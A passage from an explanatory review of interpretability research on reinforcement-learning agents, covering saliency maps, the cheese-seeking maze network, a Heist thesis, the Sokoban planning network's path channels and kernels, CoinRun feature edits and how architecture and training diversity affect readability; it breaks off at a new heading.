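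- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score lit up almost as much as the player. They manipulated the score in four ways. Play got worse by different amounts, while the maps stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.
- Also in Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to light up more. Measurement over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship, and neither did moving the enemies by hand.

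They recommended using saliency maps to find hypotheses, never as the explanation. This applies to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024), which used saliency and feature mapping on a maze network and reported features for walls and paths, along with a drift to the top right. The drift is visible in the agent's behaviour, but a claim about what the network uses to choose its moves also needs an intervention.

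Looking through channels for one that resembles cheese is just as open to wishful thinking as reading a heat map, but Mini and colleagues then changed the channels and checked how the mouse behaved. Atrey and colleagues object that masking pixels creates images the game would never produce, and the same objection could also apply to setting a channel's value by hand to +5.5. The swaps between mazes are less open to this objection because every value comes from the network's response to a real maze, although they still combine one maze's cheese with another maze's walls.

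### Several targets in one maze

In the maze, the agent had only one object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applies the same approach to Heist, another Procgen game, where the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The student used PPO to train a smaller Impala network with the five-layer design from *Understanding RL Vision*, and the network mastered the game.

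In a T-shaped maze, the student swapped the object at the end of one arm and recorded each channel's average value as the agent walked towards it. The same channels responded to all four objects, only at different levels. Their curves over time were almost parallel, with an average correlation of 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth. The student therefore found no "blue key channels" to match the cheese channels.

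If a layer's activation level encodes the target, shifting that level should change the target. To test this, the student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same constant to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Constant added | Object most affected | How often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
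| Fourth | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second | +0.3 | Red key | 75% |

The student proposes that strongly negative values mark parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and that they move toward zero as it collects each object. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If so, adding a positive constant would imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key is next. That explains why a positive constant steers the agent to the green key, but not why steering it to the red key takes a negative constant in the fourth layer and a positive one in the second. The student is unsure why, and says it's hard to know in advance which constant will produce which target.

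A better test was to set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which should erase the marks there. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. This result is less likely to be an artefact because the network normally produces zeros. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels in a region was enough to keep the agent out of it, whichever object was there.

The student also trained sparse autoencoders, five for each of two layers, with four times as many entries as channels. If the network had been storing separate "blue key" and "green key" features in overlapping channels, the autoencoders should have separated them. Instead, single entries still redirected the agent for several objects, depending on the entry's level. The student takes this as confirmation that the sharing is real, which seems a little strong. The autoencoders reproduced the layers almost perfectly, but they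 would also do so if they were barely sparse and had mostly copied the channels, and the summary gives no figure for sparsity. Most of the successful edits to single channels or entries also needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity.

With four targets, a channel's layout stays readable, but its meaning is harder to determine. Grietzer learned what channel 55 does from one frame, but that would have been impossible with these channels, so the student had to follow them through whole episodes.

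### From the cheese to a move

The maze studies have also found readable channels near the output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 post about the same mouse, compared pairs of mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 of the last convolutional layer differed sharply between them. When its values added up to more than 30, the mouse went up. In mazes like those in training, up was almost always the way to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed it.

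Channel 73 does the same for "right". When its activation was high at a decision square, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, whether or not the cheese was in the training patch. The cheese was to the right in 98% of cases when it was inside the patch, but in only 33% when it was outside.

The researcher then put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up seldom helps, and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse now found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. The researcher had the explanation before making the edit, and the result supported it. The researcher guessed that the mouse had learned to go to the top right corner early in training and never fully unlearned it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes this guess more plausible, as it found across more than 100 training sequences that goals learnt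 early can persist and influence later ones.

But channel 121 is one of many. When the researcher zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes, many action probabilities changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The dense layer then combines the channels' effects, and most of its units are usually active. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) counts how many of the 64 units in the first dense layer of Atari agents were active. Agents with ordinary trained convolutions used 55 to 64. Agents whose convolutions were frozen at their random starting weights used only 1 to 3 units for deterministic Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Having fewer active units would make an agent far easier to explain, but most agents don't have frozen random convolutions.

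The largest gap is between the map of the cheese and the "go up" channels. Somewhere in that stretch, which covers half of the second block and all of the third, the network combines the cheese with the walls and gets a direction. Linear probes on the Heist agent suggest a rough order. The identity of the next target was easiest to read in the third convolutional layer (99.3% accuracy), while the direction of movement peaked at 67.3% in the second dense layer. Direction was already readable with 63.6% accuracy in that third convolutional layer, so the two stages the student describes, choosing a goal and then planning a route, overlap a lot. Probes also can't show how the network computes the route.

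Mini and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the cheese channels. Integrated gradients suggested that it uses channels 55 and 42 very differently, and an edit to channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team could say that an edit would attract the mouse and roughly where it would fail, but they learned where it would fail by trying edits across many mazes. Predicting those failures from the weights would require an explanation of how the network finds routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) attempts such an explanation for a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

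## Why recurrent actor-critic networks may be easier to explain

Researchers have explained much of how a recurrent actor-critic network that plays Sokoban gets from an internal map to a choice of move, a step that is still unexplained for the maze network. They know which channels record its future moves, and they can tell from the weights how the network arrives at many of those moves. Because it has about 1.29 million weights, far more than Bloom's one-layer Decision Transformer, it is the strongest counterexample to the idea that transformers are easier to reverse-engineer.

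### The game and the network

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels researchers use have a board of 10 by 10 squares with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent's reward is -0.1 for each move, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

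Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC design in 2019. The version studied since, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. The input is an image with one pixel per square, which an encoder of two convolutions turns into a stack of maps. Each recurrent layer has 32 channels, each a map the size of the board. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick. After the last tick, a dense layer of 256 units combines the top layer's maps and feeds the actor and the critic. An observation therefore passes through nine layers of computation per move, but a researcher has only three sets of recurrent weights to read.

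Each recurrent layer keeps a memory $c$ and produces a hidden state $h$:

$$c \leftarrow f\odot c + i\odot j, \qquad h = o\odot\tanh(c)$$

$\odot$ means multiplying two stacks of maps entry by entry. The new content is $i$, while $j$ controls how much of it enters the memory, $f$ controls how much of the old memory stays, and $o$ scales the output. The layer computes each of these four by summing 3 by 3 convolutions of the encoded picture, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state, then squashing the sum into a fixed range.

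Researchers suspected planning because the network benefits from extra time. It solves 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels if it sees the opening position for six extra steps before it may move, compared with 76.6% otherwise. The solve rate doesn't show what useful computation the network does during those steps.

### Probing for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for a plan. They guessed that the network stores its plan for the board square by square, and tested this with two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either can also be "never".

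Each of Bush and colleagues' probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it had just 160 weights. In the middle layer, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The same probe applied to the raw picture of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. They also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for such a list took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they scored only slightly higher than probes on the raw picture.

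When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way through. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. The arrows also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra ticks.

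To test whether the network uses these arrows, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted it as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained, random probes of similar size.

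| Route edited | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly outperform the random ones, though the margin for boxes in the first layer is modest, and results from the random probes for the agent's route varied widely (a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points). All of these levels were handmade, 25 of each type with rotated and mirrored copies.

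Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had been studying the same question in a DRC(3,3) that they trained for 2 billion steps. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves fifty steps ahead. Their interventions, on hard, standard levels, had weaker results. Editing the box directions worked 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if success with any one alternative direction was enough. Editing the agent's own directions worked 7.1% and 20.7% of the time by the same measures.

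This seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who found the agent's route the easier one to edit. This is probably because the agent's directions matter only when it isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels, it was walking freely to another part of the board.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues released their network, and in 2025 an overlapping team at the research organisation FAR.AI analysed it further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by eye instead of using probes. Many of the channels, which the team called path channels, map future movement in one direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square is active if the agent will later push a box right from that square.

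They then tested the labels over 10,000 moves by editing channels to make the agent take a different action. The last column shows how often an edit succeeded, where the paper reports it.

| Group | Channels | What the channels record | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
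| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, some boxes and the agent | |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, make up the plan. To check this, the team erased these channels' memory by setting their previous values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the team did the same to the other 37 channels. To control for the difference in group size, the team also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

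The 99.7% figure is for the pooled next-action channels, which aren't part of the plan. They sit just before the output and hold the agent's next move, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the move directly. The fair comparison is between single channels and the probes. Single channels scored 86.3% against the probes' 82.5% for boxes, where the margins of error overlap, and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent. The team attributes the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

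Reading channels also showed that some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away, a distinction the probes had blurred. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The later push is stored in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, and then appears in the short-term channel.

### Why channels can carry meaning

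There is a general reason to expect single channels to be readable here and single dimensions of a transformer's residual stream not to be. Suppose someone rotates every vector in the stream by a matrix $Q$, and also rotates the weights of each component that reads from it. If a component reads the stream $x$ through a matrix $R$, then

$$R\,x = (R\,Q^{\top})(Q\,x)$$

and the component receives exactly the same input as before. With the writing weights rotated too, the network behaves identically, but every dimension of the stream now holds a mixture of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues made this point about language models. Nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes, so a researcher has to search for meaningful directions, with probes or sparse autoencoders for instance.

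The DRC's gates multiply channel by channel, so rotating the channels would change the result. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two channels have $o = (1, 0)$ and $\tanh(c) = (1, 0)$, so their product is $(1, 0)$. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, each becomes about $(0.71, 0.71)$, and their product is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Rotating that back gives about $(0.71, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The axes therefore matter to the computation, which means the DRC has a privileged basis, as the maze network does.

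A privileged basis makes readable channels possible but doesn't guarantee them. The network trained on Heist also had a privileged basis, but its channels responded to all the objects at once. To test the DRC's channels, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden state. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found already existed in a single channel, and for next-move features the autoencoders scored 5.9 points lower on F1 than the channels. Probes that could use all the channels did about as well as single channels.

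The encoder is the exception. Its two convolutions have no nonlinear function between or after them, so its channels have the same freedom to rotate as a residual stream. The team got round this by multiplying the weights together. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the encoder's convolutions and $W$ is the one through which a gate reads the result, then

$$W * (E_2 * (E_1 * \text{image})) = A * \text{image}$$

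(leaving out constants and effects at the edge of the board), where $A$ is a single 9 by 9 filter that maps the image's colours directly to the gate. Because each kind of object has its own colour, a person can look at $A$ and see that it responds to, say, a target to the right. Bloom's reading of the state token's weights also depended on a linear input stage.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) gives some reason to think that the lack of favoured axes matters in practice. The paper's residual-stream methods worked for factual recall in pretrained language models but failed for planning, which could be located only with sparse features and attention. The comparison with Sokoban is loose, since language models do not train on a planning puzzle.

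### One box on a small grid

Because the plan is laid out in channels, the team could study what the weights between those channels do. A 3 by 3 filter, or kernel, that connects one path channel to another acts as a rule about neighbouring squares. Here is an idealised example on an invented board surrounded by walls.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | agent | | | |
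| Row 2 | | box | | |
| Row 3 | | | wall | |
| Row 4 | | | | target |

The box starts at row 2, column 2, written (2,2). It can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

First, the encoder's filters start some paths. They activate "box down" and "box right" at the box's own square. They also work backwards from the target, activating "box down" at (3,4) and "box right" at (4,3), because a box pushed in that direction from either square would reach the target.

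Next, the plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time. When (2,2) is active, the forward kernel for "box down" adds activity at (3,2), because a box pushed down from (2,2) ends up there. When (4,3) is active, the backward kernel for "box right" adds activity at (4,2), because a box pushed right from (4,2) ends up at (4,3). The kernels therefore contain part of the game's rules, although nobody gave the network a model of the game.

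Other kernels handle turns. Activity in "box down" at (3,2) means the box will arrive at (4,2), so a turn kernel adds activity to "box right" at (4,2). The fragment growing backwards from the target has already reached that square, so the first route is complete. The second route joins up in the same way at (2,4). Turn kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

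The forward kernel for "box down" would also spread activity to (4,2), from which the box would have to move into the wall. Where an obstacle blocks the next move like this, negative signals from the encoder, and from channels that mark fixed objects such as targets, cancel the activity in the path channels.

Now both routes are active at (2,2), but the agent can push the box only one way. The kernels between short-term channels for different directions are negative, so each direction suppresses the others on the same square, while each channel strengthens itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that in each round a channel gains half of its lead over the other or loses half of its deficit. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15, so the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.8 in three rounds. The team calls this winner-takes-all.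 In the real network, the two routes can start almost equal, and "down" wins partly because its self-strengthening weight is larger than the one for "right".

The network then turns the plan into a move. To push the box down from (2,2), the agent must stand at (1,2) and step down, so another kernel copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels also extend paths, which connect the agent's position at (1,1) to (1,2). The grid next-action channels pick out the part of this path at the agent's square, a pooling step spreads it across the board, and the dense layer turns it into a step to the right.

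The team tested the winner-takes-all step on a level with two equally good routes. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

### How dead ends disappear

The same kernels can undo a path. If a path runs into a wall, the value at its last square becomes negative, and the kernels that extended the path carry this negative value back along it. The path weakens from its far end to the last fork, where another direction can take over.

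The clearest example is a 20 by 20 level the team built for this purpose. The path growing backwards from the target went straight at a fork, turned when it hit a wall, and ran into a second wall. The negative value there spread back to the fork, and the other branch became active and joined the path coming from the box. When the team forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on moves, taken from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where winner-takes-all also produces negative values.

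Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search, meaning that it doesn't compare several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because their probes never found a value attached to each plan. The 2025 account revises that conclusion, since the strength of a path's activation largely serves as its value. A probe for a separate value can miss this because the network doesn't have one.

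The critic plays almost no part in the account. The paper suggests that it probably just counts the active squares in the path channels. This fits a 2024 result in which probes given only each channel's average over the board explained at least 95% of the variation in the critic's output. Each move carries the same penalty, so the number of squares still to cross nearly determines the return.

### Predictions that came from the weights

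An explanation is more valuable if it predicts what will happen in cases that weren't used to build it. The team has two such results.

The network usually picks the shortest route for a box, but according to the account, it contains nothing that measures length. Kernels extend every path at the same speed, so the shortest one normally connects first and then suppresses the rest. The team tested this on a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, starting the network with each route drawn except for its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

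The paper treats this mismatch as evidence that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues its own goal by internal search. Training penalised every move, while the path channels contain no such penalty. The observation is sound, but whether the label fits depends on how strictly one defines "goal", and the paper calls the difference benign.

The other result concerns boards larger than the 10 by 10 levels the network trained on. Its dense layer accepts only that size. Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced that layer with a small probe of 135 weights, which predicts the same move 77.9% of the time and works on a board of any size. With this change the network solved many larger levels, but it failed on long zigzag corridors beyond 15 by 15.

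Activity in the path channels fades as a path gets longer, and on a 40 by 40 version of the dead-end level it disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. So the team scaled up the recurrent kernels that maintain the plan. The main text reports that a factor of 1.4 let the network solve the 40 by 40 level, but the appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity elsewhere. If the appendix is right, the repair works, but only within narrow limits. A factor of 1.2 also let the network solve zigzag corridors up to 25 by 25, though it still failed on larger ones.

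No one got as far as editing the maze network's weights to fix a failure they had diagnosed.

The main findings also appear in four more networks the team trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the original, and the averaged extension kernels looked similar. The winner-takes-all pattern appeared in most of them. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the team's manual labels (an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels), and the comparison relies on labels and averaged weights, not new interventions. Still, it makes it unlikely that the findings hold only for the original network.

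In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern was complete after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bloom's agent, by contrast, seemed to perform well long before it was interpretable. If the rest of the DRC's planning machinery forms as early, the network doesn't need a long training run to become interpretable, but the team tracked only this mechanism in detail.

### What the account leaves out

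The paper claims to give "the most detailed description of a neural network of this complexity", which may well be right. It compares its work with studies of larger language models, where the explained algorithms are simpler or the explanation holds only for a particular prompt. But the paper's title calls the work a description, and its abstract says "partially reverse-engineer".

The 21 unlabelled channels are probably a minor gap, since erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels lowered performance by only 10.5%. The labelled channels leave more unexplained. The team tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The correlation was 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for combined ones. A correlation of 66% explains a little under half of the variation. The team regards these figures as lower bounds, because a simple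 linear fit can't capture a plan that is still forming or one that the network has dropped. Even so, a label such as "box right" leaves out much of what a channel does.

There are about 24,600 small kernels from hidden channels to gates (32 × 32 channels × 4 gates × 2 sources × 3 layers), too many for anyone to read one by one. The neat forward and backward patterns come from averages over whole groups of kernels. Among the individual kernels from one "box down" channel to another, many show the ideal pattern but most don't. The team describes most of the exceptions as the same pattern shifted or with an extra square or two.

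The explanation also leaves out the memory $c$, because most information passes between steps through the hidden state. Replacing $c$ with its average at the start of every move lowered performance by 21.3%, so $c$ carries something the explanation lacks. Two behaviours also remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but nobody knows how it switches between boxes. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan wins for no visible reason.

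This took a lot of work. A person inspected every channel. Most of the maps were shifted by a square or two from the real board, and the team had to estimate each shift by regression to line them up. Some channels mark a future push with negative numbers instead of positive ones. So the DRC is easier to explain in the sense that researchers have explained more of it and can predict more from the explanation, but explaining Bloom's transformer almost certainly took less work.

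### A network shaped like its board

Much of this success may come from an unusually good match between the network and the game. Each pixel is one square of the board, and every layer's maps have the same height and width as the board, whereas pooling shrinks the maps in the maze network. Sokoban's rules are also local. A push moves a box one square, and a 3 by 3 kernel reaches one square in each direction, so a few weights can naturally represent the rule that pushing right moves a box one column over.

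If the squares of the puzzle's image were shuffled in some fixed order, the game would be the same, but neighbouring squares would no longer be adjacent in the image, and a kernel could no longer express a push as a small shift. The network would probably learn worse, and what it learned would be harder to interpret. An agent that acts on text or a list of sensor readings may have no spatial layout for its network to match.

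Recurrence probably also helps because the same kernels run at every tick, so once the team had worked out what one of them did, the explanation covered many stages of the computation. A nine-layer feedforward network would have nine sets of weights to explain. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), which starts from the DRC design, found that recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence gained from being deeper. This finding concerns performance, but shallow networks that reuse their weights also give researchers the least to explain. Recurrence isn't necessary for a readable plan, however, as Taufeeque and colleagues could also probe future box moves from a residual network with no memory.

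There is little evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, another grid game. The 2025 paper lists as a limitation that a transformer, or a recurrent network without maps, might learn a different algorithm for the same puzzle.

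## Why architecture may not be what decides

Bloom's agent made transformers look like the more readable networks, but the Sokoban results make recurrent networks look readable too. Both results may come mostly from something other than architecture. No researcher seems to have argued this explicitly, so the case has to be assembled from findings published for other reasons.

### What else differs between the studies

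| Game | Network | Learned from | Input | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | Transformer | Recorded play | 49 squares, three numbers each | One layer |
| Sorting objects into buckets | Transformer | Scripted play, then its own | Board and past rounds as tokens | Six layers |
| Maze with cheese | Convolutional | Its own play | 64 by 64 pixels | 3.5 million weights |
| Sokoban | Recurrent convolutional | Its own play | One pixel per square | 1.29 million weights |

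No two of these agents differ in only one column, so a comparison between any two of them can't isolate the effect of architecture.

Input format may matter less than it seems, at least within Sokoban. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a symbolic board with seven numbers for each square, while Taufeeque and colleagues gave theirs a colour image, and similar linear probes found a plan in both. But the image had one pixel per square, so it was almost a symbolic board already. The maze network has to locate the walls and the cheese in a real picture, which Bloom's agent never had to do.

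An easier game doesn't clearly make a network easier to explain. Avoiding balls takes one or two steps of foresight and Sokoban takes dozens, yet researchers have explained the Sokoban network more fully. A game that penalises careless moves may lead a network to learn an orderly plan that people can then find.

The amount of research on each agent also differs. Bloom wrote up his agent in one post, while the Sokoban networks have had at least three papers, including the channel-by-channel account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The Sokoban networks may seem easier to read partly because they have been studied more.

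The labels also overlap. "Transformer" describes how a network is built, while "actor-critic" describes its outputs and how it learns. The bucket-sorting agent is a transformer trained partly by an actor-critic method, and a researcher can train a convolutional network without a critic by having it copy recorded actions. In their exchange, Bloom and Turner compared two of the four combinations of architecture and training, a transformer trained without a critic and a convolutional network trained with one.

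Choosing a transformer also does not determine what the network learns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows theoretically that many different attention patterns are optimal for two-layer transformers that process correctly nested brackets, so inferring the algorithm from one head's pattern can be misleading. The result extends to larger transformers, which have at least as many solutions. Which solution a network learns must depend on something else, such as the data or the training schedule.

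### The CoinRun experiment

The best evidence that training can matter more than architecture comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020). Its agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. The agent is a convolutional actor-critic network trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. It has no memory and sees one 64 by 64 image at a time, with the character's speed shown in a corner. Because the only reward is for the coin, the critic's value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

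They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer to split that value among its activations. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F$ the rest of the network, so that $F(a)$ is the value. The attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

and its entries add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F(a) = a_1 a_2$ and $a = (2, 3)$, so the value is 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point gives 6 and 6, which is twice too much. Averaging the gradient along the path from zero gives 3 and 3.

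The team then summarised thousands of these attributions as a handful of features, each a weighted combination of channels. Most features were close to a single channel. The team could label each feature by looking at the frames where it was strongest, with labels such as coin, buzzsaw and enemy moving left.

These labels explained some of the agent's mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw.

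For a firmer test, the team edited the weights to blind the agent to one feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever lies along $v$ before that layer can use it. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and counted what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
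|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had their intended effects. The team reported no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but that is a little generous. Failures from right-moving enemies rose eightfold after the second edit, possibly because enemies can change direction. The blindness was also partial. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have other ways to detect a buzzsaw.

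### Changing only the number of levels

Hilton and colleagues then trained the same network on the same game, using fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained two agents for each set size. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had seen. A feature counted as interpretable if it kept picking out the same kind of object and its effect on the agent's value estimate made sense. The figures below are averages over both agents and, for the last column, both researchers.

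| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, but only some had mostly readable features. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and their features responded to irrelevant background objects.

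The measurements are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The team acknowledged that a rater could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value curve was, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The trend is also uneven, since between 100 and 1,000 training levels the agents got better at new levels but their features got no easier to interpret. Still, a rise from under 20% to over 80% in the share of interpretable features is hard to attribute to noisy ratings, and architecture can't explain it because all the agents had the same one.

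This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network forms interpretable features at some level of abstraction if and only if its training varies enough at that level. CoinRun randomises where objects appear, and the team found readable features mainly in the third of the five convolutional layers, where the network locates objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised colour combinations. Its rules of movement never change, and the later layers mixed objects in ways the team could not decipher.

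Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and no later study seems to have tested it on another game or on a transformer. The link between diversity and generalisation has better support. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed that agents need to train on a wide range of environments to cope with new ones.

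The Heist agent is an awkward case for the idea that varied training makes a network easier to interpret. It had the same five-layer design and randomly generated levels, yet its channels responded to every object at once. A defender of the idea could answer that the keys always came in the same order, so "which object is next" was never diverse, but a similar explanation could be found after almost any failure. Hilton and colleagues also retrained their agent with randomly drawn characters and objects. This should have helped with the early layers, but it made no noticeable difference to the images they generated to show what the channels detect. They suggested that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

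Architecture did matter to the team, but at a finer level than whether a network is a transformer or convolutional. They started from the Impala design and changed it to make it more readable. The change that seemed to help most was reducing the convolutional layers from twelve to five, which gathered the object features into one layer. They also removed the residual connections, so that all information had to pass through every layer. Advocates of transformers value those connections more than any other part of the architecture. The team didn't report the effect of removing them on its own.

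### One game, several networks

Work on Sokoban comes closest to the reverse experiment, in which the game stays the same and the architecture changes. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a feedforward convolutional network with residual connections and no memory, by the same method and for the same 250 million steps as their main DRC agent. The ResNet has 24 blocks of 32 channels each, and its feature maps stay the size of the board.

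The probes that had found a plan in the DRC also found one in the ResNet. They predicted future box pushes best around the tenth block and the agent's own steps best around the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. They drew the plan block by block for four levels, and in two of them it reached a working solution by the tenth block. Their interventions could also steer the ResNet, and worked very well in the first block, though they had to make the added vectors four times as large. They call these results preliminary.

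Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a nine-block ResNet, which has 3.07 million weights, more than twice as many as their DRC. They trained both networks with the same settings. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 84.5% on the ResNet, which they considered similar to its score on the DRC. The probe scored 72.3% on a DRC with one layer that runs once per move, and that network mostly planned only the near future.

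Recurrent and feedforward networks that learned the same game in the same way store similar plans, as one would expect if the game and the training matter most. However, all of these networks are convolutional, with feature maps that match the board, so the result doesn't show what a transformer would do. It also concerns only what the networks represent, and nobody has read the ResNet's algorithm from its weights.

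Bush and colleagues also trained two variants of the DRC, which normally runs three layers three times per move. One variant runs a single layer nine times and the other runs nine layers once, so all three designs do nine layers' worth of computation per move. Each variant was trained for 100 million steps. In the single-layer agent, the plan was easy to find and edit. In the nine-layer agent, probes could clearly read box pushes only in layers six to eight, and editing them worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, although the probes were more accurate in the eighth. How easy a network is to study can therefore depend on how its layers are arranged, even within the same family of networks playing the same game.

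### Transformer tools on recurrent language models

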